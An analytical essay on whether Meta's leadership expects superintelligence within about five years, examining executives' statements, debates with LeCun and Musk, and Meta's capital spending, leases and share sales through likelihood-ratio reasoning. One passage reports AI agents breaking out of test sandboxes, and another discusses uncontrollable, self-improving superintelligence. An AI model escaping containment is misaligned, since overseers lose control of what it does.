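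Wang and Zuckerberg agree in what they say about computing power. But Wang was worried about unconstrained self-improvement, and the only constraint he cited was Zuckerberg's limit on the share of computing power it can use. Zuckerberg's own example shows that this limit fails if the systems become efficient enough. Wang's worry therefore calls for another safeguard, but he did not propose one.

Wang and Zuckerberg differ more over what would make superintelligence safe. Wang called work on safety, alignment and security "extremely urgent". Zuckerberg thought it was a mistake to look for a technical way of making one superintelligence good for everyone, since people want different things. He would give everybody an agent of their own and let the agents check one another. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but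 if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He also argued that once billions of people trust such agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests.

That is a weak argument, because people can trust something that later turns out to be unsafe. It is also hard to reconcile with Wang's doubts. If nobody can control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, then giving one to everybody gives them all something they can't control. The two views are consistent only if the agents Meta hands out are much weaker than the systems Wang fears, or if those agents check each other as well as Zuckerberg hopes.

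Wang and Zuckerberg may also differ over delay, though Meta's conduct makes this hard to judge. Notizie.it's *Meta AI* contrasts Wang's post with Zuckerberg's rejection of calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg had warned in the essay that holding up American models "even by a month" could add significant risk. Yet Meta delayed Muse for months, and Wang presented the delay as an achievement he shared with Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg can consistently oppose government-imposed delays while supporting those a company chooses. Wang did not ask for a slowdown, and his call for "meaningfully different actions" was too vague to conflict with Zuckerberg's position.

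Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, discussed the post alongside the August essay. Neither Giella nor Lichtenberg reported a reply from Zuckerberg or Meta. On this evidence, Meta's leaders hardly differed on timing, but they differed in how they emphasized danger, and that could become a real disagreement. The gap is also much smaller than the one between Zuckerberg and LeCun, because Wang and Zuckerberg want Meta to build the same models.

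Zuckerberg may be closer to LeCun on the dangers of AI. In an October interview with Fortune, LeCun said he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes for recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). On the day of Wang's post, LeCun accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of exaggerating the dangers to make open models illegal and "stay in control". NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. Zuckerberg makes LeCun's complaint more politely in his essay, arguing that people who call AI too dangerous to share are asking for an extreme concentration of power.

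### "A rather strange kind of superintelligence"

LeCun posted about superintelligence on 22 November too, but in reply to Elon Musk, not Wang. Musk had written that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. LeCun replied that there were still no level-five self-driving cars, although a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and companies such as Musk's have billions of hours of training data. He added that robots could not come close to what an eight-year-old does with no prior training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

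NDTV (2026) collected some of the objections, including one user's point that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun would agree, since he thinks people learn to drive quickly because they already have a good model of the world. The arithmetic also supports him, because someone awake for 15 hours a day has had about 93,000 waking hours by the age of 17, and a billion hours is more than 10,000 times as many.

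Another user said that superhuman self-driving cars already carry passengers. Those cars are level four, however safe they are, so this doesn't answer LeCun. His test is demanding, though, since plenty of human drivers would also struggle on an unfamiliar mountain road in a snowstorm. A third user compared him to people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 because it couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". That is a fair warning against treating today's failures as permanent, but LeCun has been pointing to the lack of household robots for years and there still aren't any.

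LeCun did not dispute the proof, but he was right to disagree with Musk. A system that can't drive or clear a table doesn't surpass people in virtually every field, no matter how good it is at number theory.

LeCun's reply is much weaker against Wang's argument. Wang said that superintelligence was arriving, not that it had arrived, and automated AI research requires neither a robot nor a superintelligent LLM. An LLM good enough at research could invent the architecture that replaces LLMs, perhaps one built around a world model. LeCun would then be right about the method, but human-level AI could still arrive much sooner than he expects. He would presumably answer that the fundamental concepts he thinks are missing are what LLMs are least likely to supply. Part of the evidence on whether they can is how many new ideas the Riemann proof contains and how many of them came from Claude, which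 mathematicians won't know until they understand the proof.

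## What Meta's spending, contracts and statements reveal

Spending is good evidence of what a company's leaders expect only if they would have spent differently had they expected something else. We can therefore test each item in Meta's accounts by asking how much more likely it would be if Meta's leaders expected superintelligence within about five years than if they did not. The first probability divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. An item with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, however much it cost.

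To "expect" superintelligence here means to think it more likely than not. A chief executive could plan as if it were coming without expecting it, and he would still place many of the same orders as one who did expect it. This is the main reason Meta's spending is so hard to interpret.

### Whose expectation counts

Zuckerberg's timeline matters most by far because he controls Meta's shareholder votes. On 1 October 2026 he owned about 13.4% of the company but had 60.6% of the votes, according to CNA's *Explainer-Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). Nearly all his shares are Class B, which carry ten votes each, while ordinary Class A shares carry one. Shareholders who think he is wrong about AI can sell their shares, but they can't outvote him. Clubic's *13,4 % du capital, 60,6 % des voix* (2026) notes that he can choose every director alone. When Meta announced a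 third class of shares that October, the Class A holders did not vote on it because Zuckerberg could approve it alone, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026).

Investors may expect something quite different. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg described a new venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock presumably cares most about whether Meta will pay, and Meta could pay out of advertising revenue even if superintelligence never came. In October the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's shares, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026). Meta would probably spend some of that money on their chips, so they had a reason to invest whatever they thought about timelines.

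### The size of the bill

Meta forecasts that its capital expenditure will almost double in 2026, and it has signed contracts for several times the 2026 total. 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Meta's October filing, puts the company's future commitments at about $825 billion, up from about $700 billion in July.

| | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
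|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure for the year | $72.2 billion (2025) | $135–145 billion (2026 forecast) |
| Free cash flow, third quarter | $10.6 billion (2025) | −$2.1 billion (2026) |
| Leases signed but not yet begun | $182.9 billion (end of March 2026) | $355.7 billion (October 2026 filing) |
| Purchases Meta generally can't cancel alone | $237.7 billion (end of March 2026) | $454.5 billion (October 2026 filing) |
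| Payments due in 2027 under such contracts | $81.7 billion (three months earlier) | $121.4 billion (October 2026 filing) |

Portfolio reports that the negative free cash flow was Meta's first in more than ten years. Revenue for the first three quarters plus the fourth-quarter forecast comes to about $256 billion for 2026, so capital expenditure is around 55% of revenue. That is a high share for a company with no established business renting computers to others.

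Meta's spending is growing at almost the same rate as the industry's, although Zuckerberg may have a bolder view of superintelligence than his competitors do. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites figures from Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who put technology companies' infrastructure spending at $404 billion in 2025 and $790 billion in 2026, an increase of 96%. Meta's own increase, to the middle of its forecast, is 94%. Either most of the industry shares Zuckerberg's expectations, or companies will double their spending to keep up with each other whether or not they share them. The second explanation is enough by itself to bring the likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes the growth weak evidence of what Zuckerberg expects.

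Meta's spending forecast for 2026 also hardly changed while its leaders were sounding more confident. The bottom of the range rose from $125 billion in April to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October. The top stayed at $145 billion, even though Zuckerberg wrote in August that people would use superintelligence within a few years. This is not strong evidence that he didn't mean it, because suppliers can deliver only so many chips at short notice, and a change of mind in the summer of 2026 would mostly affect Meta's orders for later years.

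Those orders did increase. Leases and purchase commitments together rose 93% in about half a year, from $421 billion at the end of March to $810 billion in the October filing. This is probably the best financial evidence that Zuckerberg had become more confident about something. But the purchases include electricity and the manufacture of headsets and smart glasses, as well as computing power. Buyers also sign earlier and for longer when they fear a shortage, and Li told investors in July that the industry had built too little and that capacity would remain tight for the foreseeable future.

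The contract dates are not much more help. Some of the leases begin as late as 2036, and someone might want that much computing capacity to run a superintelligence they expected by 2031, or for advertising and video even if they expected no such thing.

Meta has agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud services over the next five years, but the amount may fall if the provider resells the capacity to other customers. A company that was sure it needed every available chip would be reluctant to let others have them. However, the deal is less than 2% of Meta's total commitments, and Meta may simply have been offering its supplier a guarantee.

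### Computers that Meta could sell at a profit

In July 2026 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was getting many offers for its computing power "at a significant premium over what we paid for it." If that was accurate, Meta could have sold any surplus at a profit at that time, even if it had built too early. A company in that position should keep building even if it sees no chance of superintelligence. This is the strongest reason to discount Meta's capital expenditure as evidence of timelines.

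It also applies only while the shortage lasts. Zuckerberg named no buyers or prices, and he was talking to people who wanted reassurance about his spending. A premium on computers Meta already owned does not mean the ones it orders for 2028 will be worth more than they cost.

Meta mostly intended to keep the computers. Zuckerberg said it would be "foolish" to sell all of them for a short-term profit when Meta could build intelligence on top of them and sell that for a multiple of the price. Turning down an immediate profit reveals more about Meta's expectations than spending money does, because it makes sense only if Meta expects a better return from another use, though that use doesn't have to be superintelligence.

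Advertising is one candidate, and it has become a stronger one. In October 2025, Li's example was a gain of little more than 2% on Instagram. In July 2026, she said that a combination of improvements to Meta's models had raised conversions on Facebook by 15.7%. Meta measured this itself, and conversions are not the same as revenue. Still, Meta took in $59.4 billion from ads in a quarter, so improvements of that size can justify a lot of servers.

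Muse, which Meta launched in September, is another. *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used it in its first six weeks, and that the large amount of computing power it needs is one reason Meta has not launched it worldwide. About 3.64 billion people use Meta's apps every day, and Muse's users equalled less than 0.3% of that number. If Meta wanted a billion users and its engineers cut the computing power per user by 90%, it would still need ten times as much as it used for the first 10 million. An agent that does tasks such as booking cinema tickets could therefore fill many data centres even if it never became more capable.

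Zuckerberg also said that a "substantial amount" of Meta's computing power goes towards training models so that the company can be a leading laboratory. Competition and hedging each explain this use easily, and better than advertising does.

### Foundations now, servers later

Li's plans for 2028 and beyond are more interesting than the totals, because she had to choose between committing early and waiting. She said in July that Meta was aiming to get as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027. For later years, it would build the data centres and networks first and wait to decide on servers until it could judge how many it needed. She said this would let Meta adjust its investment to "the pace of AI adoption."

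Li's plan to wait before ordering servers is decent evidence against Meta being nearly certain of superintelligence by 2031, but only slight evidence against Meta thinking it more likely than not. Waiting can make sense even for someone who thinks superintelligence is likely. Suppose Meta would waste $50 billion by ordering servers it didn't need, and would lose $20 billion through delay by not ordering servers it did need. It should then order early only if the chance of needing them is above 50 / (50 + 20), or about 71%. With these invented figures, a chief executive who put the chance at 60% would wait. Chips also lose value quickly, which is a reason to buy late on any timeline.

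Explaining the plan, she said that long-term growth in usage was hard to predict, but that Meta's enormous audience would let it offer valuable AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier." Better models would open new markets, she added, and Meta might need more computing power to serve them. This case for the basic investment would hold even if Meta never built a leading model, let alone a superintelligent one. She may have chosen it because it was the one investors would accept, but it still means that Meta could have built the same data centres without expecting superintelligence.

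Meta has given no spending figure for 2027. Li declined to provide one in July, when an analyst mentioned public comments about doubling capacity. In April she had expected computing power to become "even more central", according to *Meta’s CFO Says “Our Expectation Is That Compute Will Be Even More Central”* (Bleeker, 2026). *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (第一财经, 2026) reported that in October Meta again gave no specific outlook, though it said it would keep investing heavily in its core business and new AI projects. Otto's figures put industry-wide spending at $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta kept its 2026 share of the total, it would spend about $213 billion. This is a calculation, not company guidance, but it suggests that even another very large increase would only show Meta keeping pace with the industry.

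The number of years over which Meta spreads a server's cost in its accounts reflects how long the company expects the server to be useful. It is a poor guide to Meta's views on superintelligence, because a belief in rapid AI progress could justify either a shorter or a longer period, and an accountant could defend either without holding any such view. Better chips would make old ones obsolete sooner, which favors a shorter period. A shortage would keep old chips valuable for longer, and Zuckerberg's claim that people wanted to buy Meta's used capacity for more than it had cost suggests that this was happening in 2026.

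### Selling shares

On 26 October 2026, Portfolio reported that Meta was selling about $35 billion of ordinary shares and convertible preferred shares. Meta planned to sell up to $60 billion more after its new non-voting Class C shares began trading. According to Geo News, Meta's management forecast that AI could require hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, placed the start of this need in autumn 2026.

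Those forecasts show how much money Meta needs, but little about what it thinks the money will achieve. The choice to sell shares is slightly better evidence, because selling shares is an expensive way to raise money for anyone who thinks they will soon be worth far more. Suppose Zuckerberg expected superintelligence to make Meta five times as valuable within five years. He would then expect the buyers of $35 billion of shares to end up with $175 billion that the existing owners could have kept. If Meta borrowed the $35 billion at 6% instead, it would owe about $47 billion after five years. Someone confident of such a rise should therefore borrow, rather than sell shares, for as long as he could.

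Meta's debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026, and CNA reports that it turned to shares partly because debt on the necessary scale could damage its credit rating. Meta may therefore have sold shares because it was near the limit of what it could comfortably borrow, not because Zuckerberg doubted that large profits were coming. He could also expect superintelligence without expecting Meta's shareholders to get most of the benefit, particularly as he wrote in August that AI companies copy one another within months. The share sale is thus only weak evidence against the view that he expects superintelligence soon. The same is true of the $1.36 billion that Meta paid in dividends and similar payments in the third quarter, while its free cash flow was negative. Anyone who thought that chips bought now would decide the company's future could have spent that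 money on more of them, though cutting the dividend would probably have alarmed shareholders just before Meta asked them for $35 billion.

Zuckerberg was more insistent about keeping his voting power than about money. He told the board's special committee that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. He also refused rules that would have ended his special voting rights if he died, became disabled, left the company or gave up most of his stake. This would make sense if he thought the next few years would determine who directs superintelligence. But his majority was in no immediate danger. The investment bank Moelis, which advised the committee, estimated that Meta could sell about $700 billion of ordinary shares over several years before he lost it, according to Clubic.

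A proposed tax may also explain the new shares. Californians were due to vote on 3 November on a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he might owe $12 billion, and that paying it would have required selling shares that gave him control. He will be able to sell the new shares without losing any votes. Founders also like control for its own sake, and Google announced much the same arrangement in 2012, when hardly anyone in business was talking about superintelligence.

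### Pay

Zuckerberg may sell 20% of his Class C shares at once and the rest over eight years, provided he continues to run the company. The eight years run from January 2027 to January 2035, well past when he has suggested superintelligence might arrive. If he thought superintelligence would make ordinary wealth unimportant by 2031, he had little reason to negotiate over share sales in 2034. But people with confident views about the future still make long-term financial commitments, and his advisers would have wanted an arrangement that worked if he was wrong.

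Li said in July that growth in pay, excluding severance, came from technical hires, particularly AI specialists, although Meta's total headcount fell 15% in the year to September. This pattern, like the enormous offers of 2025, would also make sense whether Meta expects superintelligence or only wants a better model than Google's. Technology companies commonly spread share awards over about four years regardless of their views on AI, so an ordinary vesting period isn't evidence of Meta's timeline. A bonus that Meta paid only if a model reached a specified ability by a specified date would be far better evidence, because Meta would have had to choose the date.

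### Li's warning

Li warned Wang about the cost of a bad model at a gathering of executives in Hawaii late in 2025, telling him that "this model has to work," according to Wang's account as reported by Witman.

Li mentioned no date. A chief financial officer about to approve a near-doubling of capital expenditure would worry about the product whether she expected superintelligence in 2028 or 2058, so Li's worry is almost no evidence about timelines.

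The warning is much better evidence of what Meta stood to lose. About two months earlier, Zuckerberg had told investors that in the very worst case Meta would suffer some loss and depreciation while it grew into its extra capacity. If Li had fully believed that, one disappointing model should not have alarmed her so much. She seems to have thought that building too much would cost more than Zuckerberg had admitted in public. She could have been thinking of a lower share price and more difficult borrowing, and spare servers would not help much with either.

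If Zuckerberg privately agreed with her, his decision to go ahead is stronger evidence that he thought success was likely or valuable, since a sensible person needs better odds or a larger payoff to risk a larger loss. But he may not have agreed, and she could not overrule him. Wang's anecdote may also have improved with hindsight.

Li's statement in July 2026 that Meta could use its capacity with or without leading models is hard to reconcile with what she had told Wang. She may have changed her mind because of the shortage of computing power, or she may have been franker in Hawaii than on a call with analysts.

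### A worked example

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Zuckerberg expects superintelligence within five years. The outsider then learns that Meta is spending very heavily and has rented a large data centre on a short lease. All the probabilities here are invented.

Heavy spending is 90% likely if he expects superintelligence soon and 70% likely if he doesn't, since advertising, competition and hedging would often lead to the same spending. A short lease is 50% likely in the first case and 80% likely in the second, because someone confident of needing a building will usually try to secure it for longer.

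| Evidence | Likelihood if he expects it | Likelihood if he doesn't | Probability afterwards that he expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% |
| Heavy spending | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| A short lease | 50% | 80% | 45% |

These results come from converting the starting probability into odds and multiplying by each likelihood ratio. A starting probability of 50% is odds of 1. Heavy spending multiplies the odds by 90/70, raising them to 1.29, or a probability of 56%. The short lease multiplies them by 50/80, lowering them to 0.80, or about 45%. The lease clause therefore more than offsets the six-percentage-point increase from over $100 billion of spending.

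The calculation assumes that, among chief executives with the same expectation, heavy spenders are no more likely than others to sign short leases. That is doubtful, because a company spending most of its cash has an added reason to keep some flexibility, even if its chief executive is an optimist. If optimists who spend heavily take short leases 75% of the time instead of 50%, and the other figures stay the same, the final probability is about 55%, so the lease has hardly any effect on it.

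We can also learn only so much by adding up Meta's orders, because they aren't independent evidence. Moving from even odds to 90% confidence would take about nine independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the heavy spending. Nine chip contracts don't qualify because Meta signed them all in pursuit of the same plan, and once we know the plan exists, the ninth contract adds almost no evidence.

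The starting estimate also makes a large difference. An outsider who began at 20% would finish at about 17% on the original figures. Two people who disagreed about Zuckerberg's expectations before looking at the accounts would therefore still disagree afterwards, without either making a mistake.

### Reading interest rates

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should be high if people expect transformative AI, roughly AI that makes the economy grow explosively or wipes out humanity. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money. Long-term real rates were fairly low at the time, so the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years.

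The standard formula linking interest rates to growth is *r* = *ρ* + *θg*. Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer having things sooner, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, growth of 2% a year implies a rate of 3%, and growth of 10% implies 11%, a difference that would be easy to see. But if investors see only a 15% chance of 10% growth and otherwise expect 2%, expected growth is 3.2% and the rate rises to about 4.2%, ignoring the effect of uncertainty itself. That increase of 1.2 points could just as easily come from borrowing by governments, or by AI companies building data centres.

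Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall after the releases. If investors had taken each new model as a sign that explosive growth was closer, yields should have risen.

Neither method reveals much about Meta. An interest rate reflects the combined expectations of millions of savers, most of whom have never thought about superintelligence, while Zuckerberg can act on his own view without anyone else's agreement. Bond prices could reflect an accurate forecast of AI without showing what he believes. He might also expect a superintelligence that helps people with personal pursuits such as martial arts and cooking, which would not add much to economic growth.

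### How far to trust what they say

Although Meta's leaders often seem to say what they expect, an ambitious statement helps Zuckerberg recruit researchers and justify spending to shareholders whether or not he believes it. He regularly uses the phrase "personal superintelligence". In April 2026, Meta (2026) quoted him as being "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people", and in October he announced "major milestones" towards it. If he would use the same phrase after any good quarter, it can't help anyone tell what he expects.

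American law also makes it safer for companies to be optimistic about the future than about the present. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, shareholders generally can't win damages over a wrong forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what might change. This is why Chad Heaton, Meta's vice-president for finance, opened the July call by saying it would include forward-looking statements and referring listeners to the risks in its quarterly report. The law does not protect false statements about the present in the same way. Zuckerberg's claim that Meta was receiving offers for its computing power therefore deserves more trust than his remark on the same call about getting "closer to personal superintelligence". His 2025 claim of "glimpses" of self-improving AI was also about the present, but it was so vague that a court could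 hardly have tested it.

The same law makes the risk factors in annual reports less useful as evidence of what Zuckerberg expects. A company protects itself by warning that its AI investments may fail, that a competitor may overtake it or that AI may do harm, so Meta's lawyers would include such warnings whatever he expected. A sudden change in the wording would be more informative, though the lawyers might only be reacting to a new lawsuit.

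On the July call, Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik asked whether AI agents were about to catch on with ordinary consumers. Zuckerberg replied that many of the agents then available took "a bunch of fiddling", seemed magical for a while and then might break down. This criticism is more believable because it did not obviously help him, as he was asking investors to fund a future full of agents. He also conceded that Meta had not yet shipped its own agents.

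He conceded less than it seems, because he was mostly describing, and partly disparaging, competitors' products. Meta launched Muse about six weeks later, and he had told the same analyst that the winners would be companies whose agents "just work".

In the same answer, Zuckerberg said it was extremely unlikely that, five years from then, billions of people would not have a personal agent that understood their goals and worked on them all day and night. That is a very optimistic forecast for a consumer product, but a strangely modest picture of 2031 for anyone who expects AI to surpass the best humans in virtually every field by then. Shmulik had asked about consumers, so Zuckerberg had no particular reason to mention anything grander, and his answer should only slightly lower the odds that he expects such AI by 2031. It does suggest that he had a popular app in mind when he described the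 next five years to people who would hold him to his forecast.

A competitor's success prompted Wang's warning in November, which is better evidence of what he expects than anything in Meta's results announcements. But he does not control Meta's shareholder votes.

In July, Li listed "third-party AI token costs" among the main reasons Meta's expenses had risen 55% in a year, alongside pay, infrastructure and legal bills. Meta was paying other companies to use their AI, and the amount was large enough to matter in a quarter when it spent $42 billion. This implies that Meta's own models did not yet meet all its needs, and that a company without the best model could still buy access to a good one. Zuckerberg's case for building early depends on such access becoming much harder to buy once superintelligence arrives.
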